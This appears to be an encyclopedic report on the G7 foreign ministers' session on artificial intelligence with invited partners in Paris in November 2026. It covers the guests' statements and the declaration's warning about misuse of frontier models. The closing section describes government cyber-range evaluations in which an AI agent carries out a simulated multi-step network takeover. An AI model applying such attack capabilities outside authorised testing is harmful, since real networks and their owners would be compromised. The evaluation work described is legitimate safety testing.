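# The G7 session on artificial intelligence with invited partners, Paris, 9 November 2026

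## The Paris meeting and its session on AI

On Monday 9 November 2026 the foreign ministers of the Group of Seven (G7) met in Paris with ministors from several invited countries to discuss artificial intelligence. The session was part of a two-day meeting, hosted by France, that dealt mostly with Russia's war against Ukraine and the conflicts in the Middle East. The ministers talked in private. The public record consists of short government statements, some press reports and a joint declaration that the G7 members issued on 11 November.

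The Saudi Press Agency, the kingdom's state news agency, gave the clearest description of the agenda, which Arab News published that evening in *Saudi FM takes part in G7 session on AI* (2026). According to the agency, the ministers discussed what rapid advances in technology and in frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, mean for the strategic environment and international security. They also discussed how to strengthen international coordination on AI risks and how to balance innovation with the safe and responsible development and use of the technology.

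The next morning, Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi FM Attends G7 Meeting in Paris* (2026) listed the same subjects in the same order, but with "advanced technologies and models" where Arab News had "frontier AI models". The two reports are so similar that they are almost certainly English versions of one Saudi text, so they count as one source.

On the day of the session, the German Federal Foreign Office announced in *Overcoming global challenges with strong partners* that the ministers would discuss the effects of AI on peace and security, and it mentioned both the technology's opportunities and its risks. On 10 November the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, confirmed that the G7 had discussed AI, and he called for new coordination involving foreign ministers, as the Turkish news site Haberler reported in *Fransa Dışişleri Bakanı Barrot, G7'de yapay zeka için yeni koordinasyon istedi*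 (2026).

### The G7, its presidency and its guests

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. It has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat, and its declarations are political commitments that are not legally binding. In *Foreign Ministers’ Meeting* (2026), France Diplomatie's press kit for a G7 meeting in March, Barrot traced the group to a 1975 summit at Rambouillet and to the first oil crisis.

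G7 leaders hold a summit once a year. Ministers for each field meet between summits, and the foreign ministers handle wars, sanctions and regional crises. For 2026, France planned two informal gatherings of the foreign ministers, at the Munich Security Conference in February and the United Nations General Assembly in September, and two formal meetings, in March and November. The leaders' summit in Évian was in June, between the two formal meetings. The French ministry intended to use the November meeting to review the work the G7's expert groups had done over the year.

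One member holds the G7 presidency each calendar year. Canada held it in 2025 and France in 2026. The presidency has no power over the other members' policies, and a joint declaration needs every member's consent. Its influence comes from choosing the venue, setting the programme, deciding which outsiders to invite and to which sessions, and presenting the results to the press. In 2026 France invited what Barrot called "major emerging economies and regional partners", arguing that reforming global institutions and fighting cross-border threats require commitments from states outside the G7 as well.

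An expanded session includes invited partners. In March, the French programme labelled each of these sessions "G7 and partners" and named the partners, who varied by topic. Saudi Arabia, Brazil, South Korea and India joined the session on global governance. For the dinner on reconstruction that evening, France added Ukraine and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development. The members discussed other subjects without partners. According to France Diplomatie's *Foreign Ministers’ Meeting of G7 Member States at the Abbaye des Vaux-de-Cernay* (2026), Barrot discussed Iran, Sudan, Venezuela, Cuba, Haiti and the Indo-Pacific with his counterparts from the G7 and the EU.

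Guests can speak and meet the members bilaterally, but they are not parties to the ministers' declaration. Attending a discussion of AI risks therefore does not commit a guest to anything the G7 later publishes on the subject.

### The two days in Paris

The German Federal Foreign Office published an agenda with Ukraine at the top. This item covered support for Kyiv, pressure on Moscow and the shadow fleet (the ships Russia uses to export oil despite sanctions). The Middle East came next, including Israel and the Palestinian territories, Iran, Yemen, Lebanon, Syria, and the safety of shipping in the Strait of Hormuz and the Red Sea. The Horn of Africa and Sudan were another item. The ministry's summary of the talks mentioned AI last, after the words "in addition". Canada expected to discuss Haiti and hybrid threats, meaning hostile acts short of open war.

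AI was thus one of about half a dozen subjects. It had its own session, which is the only evidence of how much time it received. In March, France allotted an hour and a half to the expanded session on global governance and two hours to the one on cross-border threats. If the Paris session was of similar length, it took up a small part of the two days.

The press paid the AI session even less attention. Before the meeting, French diplomats told Agence France-Presse (AFP) that the Middle East would be the main subject (Noovo Info, *Les ministres du G7 réunis en France*, 2026). The United States had launched strikes on Iran in the spring without its allies' approval, and the blockage of the Strait of Hormuz that followed had driven up energy prices. American-mediated talks between Russia and Ukraine were due to open in Abu Dhabi on the Tuesday. The meeting was also the first foreign trip by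 the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, since the Democrats had won the midterm elections, and reporters were watching for a change in American policy. AFP's summary of the first day, published by Boursorama as *Au G7 à Paris, le ton se veut conciliant* (2026), opened with the ministers' conciliatory tone and their doubts about the coming talks on Ukraine.

The meeting took place at the French foreign ministry on the Quai d'Orsay, in the Salon de l'Horloge. AFP named the room as the venue for the meeting as a whole and did not say when the AI session began. France had printed an hour-by-hour programme in March, but the official statements on the November meeting give dates and subjects but no times. Reports place the session between Monday morning, when Rubio landed, and 21:45 Paris time, by which point Arab News had published the Saudi account. By 19:16 AFP had published a photograph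 of Barrot welcoming G7 and guest ministers that day, though the caption does not connect it with AI.

It is not certain who chaired the session. Barrot, as host, would ordinarily have done so. However, Affaires mondiales Canada's *La ministre Anand participera à la réunion des ministres des Affaires étrangères* (2026), issued on 8 November, announced that the Canadian foreign minister, Anita Anand, would "animer" discussions on Haiti, AI, Ukraine and hybrid threats. The French verb can mean to lead a discussion or to moderate it. Anand could have introduced and steered the discussion while Barrot chaired, and an announcement made the day before shows only what Canada expected.

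The G7 foreign ministers met in Paris on 9 and 10 November, according to the first sentence of their declaration, which the presidency published as France Diplomatie's *Joint declaration following the G7 Foreign Ministers Meeting in Paris* (2026). The meeting was originally planned for Marseille, and the French press kit still listed that city in March. The organisers later moved it to Paris, where it would coincide with the Paris Peace Forum, according to a Reuters report that EconoTimes relayed in *Anita Anand to Lead G7 Talks on Russia’s War on Ukraine* (2026). A story by South Korea's Yonhap agency, published as The Korea Herald's *FM Cho to attend G7 foreign ministers' meeting in Paris next week* (2026), mistakenly placed the meeting in Marseille, although its headline and first sentence said Paris.

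### From shipping lanes to AI

A year earlier, Canada hosted the G7 foreign ministers in the Niagara region on 11 and 12 November 2025 and invited seven other foreign ministers as guests. Kirton (2025) described the programme in *The Substantial Performance of the 2025 G7 Foreign Ministers at Niagara*. The G7 ministers opened with a working dinner on global peace and security. The guests joined them on the second day for a working lunch on energy security and critical minerals, the raw materials on which much modern industry depends, and for an outreach session on maritime security.

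The members' Niagara statement also covered those subjects. Kirton counted 18 commitments in it, including four on maritime security and three on economic resilience, energy and minerals. More than a third of the commitments were therefore on subjects the G7 had discussed with its guests, though the count does not show that the guests changed the text. AI was not among the statement's nine subjects.

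France gave the guests a larger part in the work at the meeting on 26 and 27 March 2026, held at the Abbaye des Vaux-de-Cernay outside Paris. They joined discussions on the reform of global governance (mainly UN peacekeeping and the delivery of humanitarian aid), on reconstruction in Ukraine and the Middle East, and on what France called cross-cutting threats, especially drug trafficking and organised crime. Several of these discussions led to projects, including a task force of G7 members on keeping drugs out of ports. The French communiqué on the meeting does not mention AI, and France did not include AI among the areas in which it then proposed to develop initiatives over the year.

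AI was also discussed at other G7 meetings in the following months. The digital ministers, who form a separate track, agreed the *G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Declaration* (2026) on 29 May, also in Paris. It includes commitments on AI safety and adoption. In June the leaders discussed AI with guests at Évian, in an outreach session entitled "Ensuring a Safe, Rapid and Efficient Rollout of Artificial Intelligence". IANS reported in *G7 Summit* (2026) that India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, spoke there.

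The G7 had therefore discussed AI with outsiders before the expanded session of 9 November. This session differed in who discussed AI and how they framed it. The Évian title presents AI as something to roll out quickly and safely, whereas the foreign ministers, by the Saudi account, began with the strategic environment and international security. Barrot also called for foreign ministers to be included in coordination on AI, a subject that technology ministers had been handling.

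### The evidence for a closed meeting

The Canadian, German and South Korean ministries all issued statements before the meeting. These statements are good evidence of what each government wanted to raise and who was invited, but they cannot show that a discussion went as planned or took place at all.

The Saudi text is a readout, a government's own short account of a meeting it attended. It is the best evidence that the session happened and of what was up for discussion. But governments write readouts to show their ministers at work, and they rarely mention a quarrel. This one lists topics and no positions, so it doesn't show whether the ministers agreed about frontier AI. Some readouts are more detailed. Kirton could take the starting time (8:52 p.m.), the length (just over two hours) and several of the Japanese minister's points from the Japanese foreign ministry's overview of the opening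 dinner at Niagara.

Barrot's remarks on 10 November carry the host's authority, but they have the same weakness as a readout, because a minister who speaks after a meeting also argues for what should come next. News agencies are more independent, and their reporters can compare delegations' accounts while their photographers can confirm who was in the building. But they too depend on what delegations choose to tell them about the talks.

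The declaration carries the most weight, because every member had to accept its wording. Haberler summarised its passage on AI in *G7 dışişleri bakanları Paris'te yapay zeka yönetişiminde güvenliğin altını çizdi* (2026). Officials usually negotiate such texts line by line, partly in advance, so a sentence in the declaration may not reflect anything a minister said on the Monday. The *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) is a separate text with different signatories, which the Élysée, the French president's office, published on the evening of the session.

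The Paris declaration gives less information about the guests than its predecessor. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Joint Statement of G7 Foreign Ministers’ Meeting in the Niagara Region* (2025) opens by welcoming the seven guests by country and listing the discussions they joined. The Paris text opens by naming only the members and the EU's High Representative, so readers have to identify the guests at the AI session from what individual governments published and from photographs.

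## The invited states: who came and what each said

Saudi Arabia, Egypt, South Korea, Ukraine and Brazil sent their foreign ministers to Paris as guests. The evidence that they attended the AI session varies by country. The Saudi and Egyptian ministers attended, according to accounts from those countries, and only the Egyptian account describes what a guest said there.

### The guest list

On 9 November the German Federal Foreign Office announced that the foreign minister, Johann Wadephul, would meet his G7 counterparts and the ministers of the five guest states that day. The director of the World Food Programme, the UN's food aid agency, was also invited. Arab News named the same five states that evening, as did *Brasil marca presença em reunião do G7 sobre Oriente Médio* (2026), from Sputnik Brasil, the Portuguese-language service of a Russian state media group. The three lists may all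 come from an announcement by the French presidency, so their agreement is better evidence of who was expected than of who came.

An AFP photograph confirms that three of the ministers were present. Its caption, which Boursorama published on the Monday evening, names Prince Faisal bin Farhan of Saudi Arabia, Cho Hyun of South Korea and Mauro Vieira of Brazil among the ministers Barrot welcomed that day. It does not name Badr Abdelatty of Egypt or Andrii Sybiha of Ukraine, but the omission is weak evidence of absence, because Abdelatty gave a speech in the AI session the same day.

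India was a guest in March but was on none of the three lists. Sputnik Brasil reported that five countries were invited, which suggests that France did not invite India this time. But a list published on the day of the meeting might leave out a country that had declined earlier, and no official explanation has been found.

The World Food Programme was probably invited for reasons unrelated to AI. Sputnik Brasil reported that humanitarian aid was on the official agenda. At the same G7 meeting, Abdelatty warned that conflicts, climate change and disrupted supply chains were driving up food prices and straining developing countries, according to Egypt Independent's *FM highlights food security as pillar of international peace, stability at G7* (2026).

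Qatar's prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Abdulrahman Al Thani, is unlikely to have been at the AI session on Monday. He met Donald Trump that day, according to the AFP report in Noovo Info's *Réunion sur le Proche et Moyen-Orient en marge du G7 en France* (2026). The photographs of him in Paris date from Tuesday and show a separate meeting on the Middle East, which Barrot had called on the margins of the G7. Only the French, German, British, Italian, Saudi and Qatari ministers took part.

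The guests seem to have been chosen mainly for reasons other than AI. The German ministry said that Sybiha's attendance would bring Kyiv's perspective into the talks on the war, and it discussed the Egyptian and Saudi ministers' participation under the heading of the Middle East. So at least three of the five guests had an obvious reason other than AI to be in Paris.

### Who attended the AI session

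In March France had invited different guests to different sessions, so a minister in Paris on 9 November did not necessarily attend the AI session. The Saudi account describes it as an expanded session of the G7 "and invited partners", without naming them. This wording suggests that all five could attend, but the account confirms only that Prince Faisal did.

At 17:52 and 17:56 local time (16:52 and 16:56 in Paris), two Cairo newspapers published accounts of Abdelatty's speech, both in the past tense. Unless the Egyptian ministry released its text in advance, he had finished speaking by about 16:50 Paris time. The Saudi report did not appear until 21:45, so the Egyptian reports narrow the possible time of the session by almost five hours.

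Brazil's foreign ministry had included debates on AI in Vieira's programme, according to Sputnik Brasil. The outlet's article, last updated at 16:44 Paris time, also mentions an image from the event in which Vieira stands beside Marco Rubio. He was therefore at the meeting by the time the AI session was under way or had just ended. Together, the programme and the image make it more likely that he attended the session.

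The evidence for Cho is similar but a little weaker. A photograph in The Korea Herald's *Top diplomats of S. Korea, France discuss ties, Ukraine war* (2026) shows Barrot welcoming him on the Monday, and the South Korean ministry had expected the meeting to cover AI. However, the ministry was describing the agenda of the whole meeting, not the sessions Cho would attend. There is no comparable evidence for Sybiha.

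### Egypt

Elwatan News' *عبدالعاطي يشارك في الاجتماع الوزاري لمجموعة السبع* (2026) has the fullest account of Abdelatty's speech. Gomaa's *وزير الخارجية يشارك في الاجتماع الوزاري لمجموعة السبع* (2026), the other Cairo report, has almost the same wording, so both newspapers probably printed a text from the ministry.

Abdelatty began by calling AI a main driver of economic growth and of innovation in health, education, agriculture and public administration, and he said that it must serve people. He said Egypt had founded a National Council for Artificial Intelligence, launched a national strategy and adopted a national framework for AI governance in 2026. The government wanted to use AI in public services and priority sectors, work with private companies and support research.

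The rest of Abdelatty's speech was about who should make the rules for AI. Egypt had helped to draft the African Union's continental AI strategy and had contributed to similar Arab initiatives. He wanted African and Arab states to take an active part in developing and governing the technology, in ways that respected their priorities. He called for inclusive and balanced international frameworks that would benefit every country. He also praised the United Nations' work and welcomed its new independent international scientific panel on AI and its new global dialogue on AI governance.

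This was a pointed argument to make to the G7, a small group of rich countries that does not include Egypt. Abdelatty praised the institutions of the UN, where Egypt is a member and the African and Arab states have many votes. In the published account, he did not object to the G7 discussing AI.

The Egyptian account describes a session on "AI governance" and a speech about growth, national institutions and fair participation, while the Saudi account begins with frontier models and international security. The two almost certainly describe the same session, since there is no sign of a second one on AI that Monday. The Egyptian account does not mention frontier models, military uses or loss of control (when people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system). But a ministry's summary is selective, so Abdelatty may have raised some of these subjects.

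Egypt's president, Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, had taken part in the AI session at the Évian summit on 17 June. Vetogate's *السيسي يشارك في جلسة "ضمان نشر آمن وسريع وفعال للذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) reported in its headline that he called for strengthening the governance of AI, continuing to develop the technology and avoiding its risks. His spokesman said the leaders and company chiefs at the session had agreed that AI brought both opportunities and risks, that every country needed a clear roadmap and suitable legislation, and that countries should coordinate more closely. Five months later, Abdelatty could cite Egypt's council, strategy and framework to present it as a country that had done its part at home.

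### Saudi Arabia

Prince Faisal certainly attended, but the Saudi readout attributes no remarks to him. Its language about balancing innovation with safe and responsible development may reflect the kingdom's own position, the French agenda or a general point that everyone present would have accepted.

Judging by the readout, Saudi Arabia wanted the public to know that it had joined the G7's discussion of AI, even though it did not reveal what it had contributed. Prince Faisal also met the German, South Korean, French and British ministers in Paris, and discussed regional diplomacy and the safety of shipping with Wadephul, but Arab News took its headline from the AI session and put the bilateral meetings near the end.

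### South Korea

On 5 November the South Korean ministry said it expected the meeting to address AI and the Middle East. According to The Korea Herald, the ministry's spokesperson, Park Doo-soon, said the country was taking part to strengthen its partnership with the G7 and improve its standing "as a globally responsible country". No account of what Cho said in the AI session has emerged.

South Korean Foreign Minister Cho met Rubio and Canada's Anita Anand separately. According to Haberler's *Güney Kore Dışişleri Bakanı Cho, Paris'te Rubio ve Anand ile görüştü* (2026), the talks covered North Korea, high-level contacts and cooperation on AI, defence and supply chains, though AI may have come up with only one of the two ministers. Its listing alongside defence and supply chains suggests that the ministers were thinking about industrial and strategic cooperation at least as much as about AI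 risks.

Published accounts of Cho's other meetings do not mention AI by name. He and Barrot agreed to expand cooperation in high-tech industries. Prokerala's *Top diplomats of South Korea, France discuss ties, Ukraine war* (2026) reported that he and Prince Faisal agreed to do the same in nuclear energy, "cutting-edge technologies" and the defence industry. High-tech industries and "cutting-edge technologies" could include AI, but neither phrase is evidence that the ministers discussed it.

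The clearest recent statement of South Korea's position predates the November session. On 17 June, during the Évian summit, President Lee Jae Myung told the heads of leading AI companies at a working lunch that the international community had two main tasks to tackle together, "sharing" and "safety" (Kim, 2026, *G7 참석 李대통령, 글로벌 AI기업과 업무오찬…'공유·안전' 강조*). *President proposes sharing of AI with world, has chat with Trump* (Korean Culture and Information Service, 2026), published on the government's website, explains that by "sharing" Lee meant that all countries should share the benefits of advances in AI and grow together.

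Lee's first task is close to what Abdelatty asked for in Paris, and the second is closer to the security questions in the Saudi account. The two tasks could conflict if sharing meant giving every country the most capable models, because wider access makes misuse easier. But a government can share the benefits of AI, for example through cheaper services or training, without handing over the models.

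### Brazil and Ukraine

Vieira's programme included AI, global governance and stability in the Middle East, but no account of his remarks on AI has come to light.

At the Évian summit, Brazil supported the G7's text on protecting minors and rejected others, according to *G7 encerra cúpula com adesão parcial do Brasil* (Levorato, 2026). The G7 can therefore ask its guests to support individual texts, and Brazil is willing to refuse. Brazil's choices at Évian show how it treats G7 texts in general, but not what it thinks about frontier models.

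Sybiha's part in the meeting centred on the war. The Ukrainian ministry said that his talks with Barrot on air defence, energy and sanctions opened Ukraine's participation, which also included a special "G7+Ukraine" session. 24 Kanal's *ПВО, энергетика и санкции* (2026) reported this at 10:12 Kyiv time (9:12 in Paris) on the Tuesday, so the talks must have taken place on the Monday or very early on the Tuesday. If the talks did come first, Sybiha could have attended Monday's AI session only if he had met Barrot before it.

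The special session took place on 10 November and covered air defence, financial aid, energy, food security and shipping in the Black Sea, according to h.ua's *Сибіга в Парижі представив оборонні та енергетичні потреби України на зустрічі G7* (2026). This is a weak source, because the page is time-stamped the morning of 9 November but describes the next day's events as finished. It also reports that France, Ukraine and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development held a donor conference in Paris on the day of the AI session, Monday 9 November, to pay for repairs to the protective arch over the Chornobyl nuclear plant. None of these accounts attributes a remark about AI to Sybiha.

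| State | Minister | Evidence of presence in the AI session | On record about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | Prince Faisal bin Farhan | Direct: the Saudi readout, in Arab News | The subjects of the session, but no remarks of his own |
| Egypt | Badr Abdelatty | Direct: accounts of his speech, in Elwatan News and by Gomaa | AI as a driver of growth; a role for African and Arab states; support for the UN's work |
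| South Korea | Cho Hyun | Indirect: at the meeting that day; his ministry expected AI on the agenda | No known remarks in the session; AI in talks with Rubio, Anand or both. Said elsewhere: Lee's call in June for "sharing" and "safety" |
| Brazil | Mauro Vieira | Indirect: at the meeting that day; AI in his programme, according to Sputnik Brasil | No known remarks |
| Ukraine | Andrii Sybiha | None beyond his place on the guest list | No known remarks |

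## What the G7 members said and what they agreed

In their declaration, the G7 ministers warned that hostile states and groups could use frontier AI models to carry out cyberattacks, commit crimes, and obtain or improve weapons. They agreed to keep discussing the problem. Press summaries of the text mention no new body to deal with it. France had proposed one, but the United States reportedly rejected the proposal a few days before the meeting.

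The views of individual ministers are harder to establish than the joint text. Most of their governments' known statements on AI were made before or after the session, or at another event.

### France's proposal and the American refusal

Barrot's remarks of 10 November, which Haberler had published by 16:20 Paris time, are the closest thing to an account of the session from inside the G7. According to the site's summary, he called for coordination that included foreign ministers but did not claim that his colleagues had agreed to it. AI was one of several topics he addressed, and he also warned that the United States and Iran might still resume attacking each other.

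France had been working on something similar for weeks. The G7's digital ministers met online on 20 October, and their chair's statement on the security of frontier AI listed a high-level group of experts as an option, according to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明* (2026). The presidency normally doesn't need every member to approve the wording of a chair's statement. It may have chosen that form because the members disagreed, or because a short online meeting left no time to negotiate a joint text.

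On 5 November, four days before the Paris session, *Μπλόκο των ΗΠΑ στη γαλλική πρωτοβουλία για την ασφάλεια της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης στην G7* (2026), in the Greek newspaper To Pontiki, reported that the United States had blocked a French initiative on AI safety in the G7. Citing Politico, it said Washington had rejected a proposal for a joint group to assess risks and exchange information. This may be the expert group that the digital ministers had considered, but the two descriptions are not similar enough to be sure.

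A joint group would have affected the members unequally. Most leading frontier developers are American, so the United States would probably have had the most information to share. The other members would have been assessing mainly American products. That would be a reason for the United States to refuse, though it may have had others.

Barrot's call for coordination five days later could mean that France was trying again with a different set of ministers, or, more loosely, that it wanted foreign ministries to join work that digital ministries already do. One argument for including foreign ministries is that they handle sanctions, treaties and accusations against other states, which digital ministries do not. But they have less technical expertise, and a second set of talks could duplicate the first.

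Rubio's own position on AI is less clear than his government's, and his meeting with Cho may not have covered it. The Associated Press' *G7 talks in Paris to focus on unresolved global crises* (2026) does not mention AI in its headline or summary, which are about those crises and American foreign policy.

The United States objected to the French proposal but accepted the declaration, including its warning that frontier models are dangerous in the wrong hands.

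### The other members

Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, when it is due to hold the group's presidency, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). The Lebanese site published this late on 9 November and connected it with a separate meeting that President Emmanuel Macron had organised, so it is not evidence of what the British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the other G7 foreign ministers. An AFP photograph on Boursorama places Miliband at the G7 meeting that day, along with Rubio and the Italian foreign minister, Antonio Tajani.

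The G20 would bring in China and India, which were not on the guest list in Paris. Saudi Arabia, Brazil and South Korea are also members, and would help to write its texts instead of attending as guests. But the G20, like the G7, works by consensus and includes the United States, so moving the discussion there would not remove an American objection.

The German Federal Foreign Office named three urgent issues in the opening paragraph of its announcement: the war in Ukraine, the crisis in the Middle East, and the opportunities and risks of AI. Wadephul did not mention AI in his statement before leaving for Paris. He spoke about the value of frequent meetings, listed several recent ones, including the G20 summit in Atlanta, and said Germany used its role in such groups to protect European interests.

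Canada had expected Anand to lead or moderate the discussion of AI, but that announcement did not give her position. The prime minister's office gave a clearer sign of Canadian policy. *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026), from the Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı, cites the office's account that Canada and France were the only G7 members among the first six governments to sign the Paris Call.

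Italy's part in the AI discussion is unclear. LaPresse's *G7 ministri Esteri a Parigi, Tajani accolto da Barrot* (2026) opens with the conflicts in Ukraine and Iran as the centre of the talks. The declaration credits Italy with related work as chair of the Tallinn Mechanism, which coordinates civilian cyber assistance to Ukraine.

The best evidence of Japan's interests is in the declaration. The ministers promised to continue their discussions through the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan started in 2023 during its G7 presidency. That process produced voluntary principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Japan would have had good reason to want its own initiative in the text, but every other member accepted it too, so the reference does not prove that Japan proposed it.

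The EU's High Representative, who speaks for the Union on foreign policy, joined the ministers in issuing the declaration, so the EU is also a party to the warning about frontier models. The declaration does not extend the EU's AI law to the other members.

### The passage on frontier models

France Diplomatie and the British and German foreign ministries published the declaration on 11 November. Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement following the G7 Foreign Ministers’ Meeting in Paris* (2026) is the same text under a slightly different title. The ministers had finished it by 4:21 Paris time that morning, when Nippon.com published *G7 Foreign Ministers Adopt Statement Addressing Ukraine* (2026), more than nine hours before the British government posted the text. That left about a day and a half after Monday's AI session for anything said there to influence the wording.

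Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *G7外相がパリで共同宣言* (2026) gives the fullest account of the AI passage, which its staff translated from the English text on the French ministry's site. Haberler gave a shorter summary in Turkish. Both are paraphrases, so they are better evidence of what the passage covered than of how strongly it was worded. The exact wording matters because "we will" is stronger than "we intend to" and much stronger than "we discussed".

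According to the Japanese account, the declaration has 17 headings. The first eight cover regions or countries, beginning with Ukraine, and the other nine cover themes such as food security, forced displacement and organised crime. "Frontier models" is the sixteenth, between satellite infrastructure and economic security. Its position is a weak guide to its importance, because the regional crises are grouped first, but the heading confirms that the ministers were dealing with frontier AI rather than AI in general.

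In the passage, the ministers first acknowledged that frontier models offer scientific and economic opportunities, then turned to the risks. The German announcement also mentioned both.

They then said that malicious actors, both states and non-state groups, might misuse the models. Including states makes this a matter of foreign policy as well as policing, because a government that suspects another government has to decide whether to accuse it publicly and how to respond.

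Nihon Jiji Shimbun found China named only in the passages on military supplies to Russia and on Taiwan. The AI passage does not name the states it refers to, although the ministers were willing to accuse North Korea of hostile activity online, expressing concern about its cybercrime and theft of cryptocurrency. Leaving the states unnamed may have made agreement easier, and it avoids accusing a government with which some members may want to discuss AI.

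The ministers had in mind misuse for cyberattacks, crime, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive (CBRNE) capabilities. They mentioned both acquiring CBRNE capabilities and strengthening them. A safeguard that stops a novice group from getting basic instructions may do little to hinder a state laboratory, which might use a model to improve an existing weapons programme.

All the dangers in the two summaries come from people who intend harm. Neither summary mentions loss of control, accidents, or the use of AI by the members' own armed forces. The summaries are narrower than the subject Germany had announced, the effects of AI on peace and security, and the Saudi description of the session. The ministers may have discussed these other dangers without agreeing on language about them, or the summaries may be incomplete.

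Haberler also reported that the ministers stressed strengthening security in the governance of AI. The Turkish word it used, *güvenlik*, can mean either "security" or "safety". AI security usually means protecting models from theft and attack and preventing hostile use, while AI safety also covers whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Given the rest of the passage, "security" is the more likely meaning.

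Finally, the ministers said they would continue their discussions through the Hiroshima AI Process and other channels. This is the only undertaking in either summary. It has no reported deadline and creates no new institution. Neither summary mentions a request to anyone outside the group, such as for companies to test their models before release or report serious incidents to governments.

The reference to other channels allows the coordination Barrot wanted but does not establish it. The G7 has handled the Hiroshima process mainly through its digital ministers, so a promise to use that process does not by itself give foreign ministers a new role. If France asked for such a role in the negotiations, it either failed to get it or accepted wording vague enough to allow it later.

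### How firm the AI passage is

The ministers wrote about Ukraine and Iran at much greater length than about frontier models. The Ukraine passage runs to seven paragraphs and about 450 words in English, and the Iran passage to four paragraphs and about 400 words. Nihon Jiji Shimbun summarised the passage on frontier models in two sentences and the Ukraine passage in four paragraphs. Newspapers give more space to what interests their readers, so its coverage is only a rough guide to the length of the original.

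The table compares the AI passage with those two and with three of the other thematic passages. It follows the English text for Ukraine and Iran, and the Japanese account for the rest.

| Passage | States or groups accused | What the ministers undertook or encouraged | Body or framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Russia; North Korea, Iran and China for helping it | More financial and material support for the winter; continued action against Russia's three suppliers | Existing coordination on sanctions and cyber aid |
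| Iran | Iran | Full application of restored UN sanctions; continued pressure if diplomacy fails | UN Security Council resolutions |
| Maritime and port security | Drug traffickers | Protection of ports from smuggling | A new network of ports, with Brazil and South Korea |
| Satellite infrastructure | None reported | Cooperation on sharing information about incidents and on recovery exercises | None reported |
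| Economic security and critical minerals | None reported | Fewer strategic dependencies and more varied supply chains | An expanded minerals alliance; a platform for coordinating on economic coercion |
| Frontier models | Unnamed states and non-state groups | Continued discussion | The existing Hiroshima AI Process |

The largest difference is in what the ministers demanded of others. They urged Iran to stop supporting armed groups, end its attacks on civilian ships in the Strait of Hormuz and resume full cooperation with the UN's nuclear inspectors. Observers can later check whether Iran has done any of these things. A promise to continue discussions is very hard to break, and keeping it doesn't require any government or company to change what it does.

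The wording on the wars is firmer in some places than in others. The ministers "acknowledged the need" to meet Ukraine's financing needs for 2027 and beyond, without naming a sum, and "discussed" increasing the pressure on Russia's war economy. Much of the text reaffirms earlier positions. The strongest commitment on Ukraine is probably that they "decided to step up our financial and material support" for the winter, though they gave no figure for this either.

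The subjects also differ in ways that have little to do with how seriously the ministers took them. On the wars, the ministers could condemn attacks that had already happened and repeat positions their leaders had settled at Évian. On AI, they were describing what someone might do with a technology, mostly without an incident or culprit to point to. Foreign ministries also had less agreed language to draw on, since AI was not in their Niagara statement a year earlier.

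These reasons explain the lack of condemnation better than the lack of practical measures. The thematic passages on ports and minerals also deal with continuing problems, and there the ministers created or enlarged groups to work on them. On satellites, they encouraged countries to share information about incidents, which is close to what the rejected French group would have done for AI. A foreign ministers' declaration could evidently include such measures. The reported American refusal is the most likely reason this one had none for frontier models, since a single member can keep a proposal out of a joint text.

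Even so, the heading on AI is new. The G7's foreign ministers now have a common position on frontier models, and officials can build on the wording at later meetings. But AI was one of many additions, as the ministers covered 17 headings in Paris, compared with nine subjects at Niagara the year before.

### What the declaration means for the guests

The whole declaration is in the name of "We, the G7 Foreign Ministers" and the EU's High Representative. That "we" does not include the five guests, even if all of them attended the discussion of AI. The G7 ministers also spoke only for themselves in the Niagara statement of November 2025, in which they welcomed their guests.

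As guests, Saudi Arabia and Egypt had no vote on the declaration, so it does not show whether either government considers frontier models a source of nuclear or biological danger.

Guests can take on commitments when the G7 asks them to join a particular project and they accept. For example, the G7 launched the port network against drug smuggling in the same declaration together with Brazil and South Korea, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun. The summaries of the AI passage mention no similar project, so neither country has taken on an obligation about frontier models by coming to Paris.

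The summaries also do not mention the more inclusive approach, with a role for the UN, that Abdelatty had favoured. The ministers referred instead to a process that the G7 had created. Abdelatty's speech probably came too late to change a text that officials would have been drafting for some time, and a two-sentence summary could easily omit a passing reference to the UN. As reported, though, the members invited the guests to discuss the risks of frontier AI and then themselves chose the channels for continuing that discussion.

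## How frontier AI affects international security

The Saudi readout lists the effect of frontier models on international security first among the session's subjects. No published account names a test, an incident or a war that the ministers discussed on that topic. By 9 November they could have drawn on a good deal of public evidence, most of it about cyberattacks, because evaluators can measure hacking more directly than most other dangerous skills.

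### Cyberattack

The longest series of public measurements comes from the AI Security Institute, which the British government set up in 2023 to test frontier models. In its simpler exercises, a model must exploit a weakness in one system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. To imitate a real intrusion, which takes dozens of steps across many machines, the institute builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. Its specialists set up the computers and services, usually leave a chain of weaknesses among them, and give an AI agent a goal, such as finding a protected piece of data. Working alone, the agent has to plan a route, move between machines and recover when something fails. The evaluators count the steps it completes before it uses up a fixed allowance of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes.

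In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The attack runs from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and the institute estimated that it would take people about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. But the network had no defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access.

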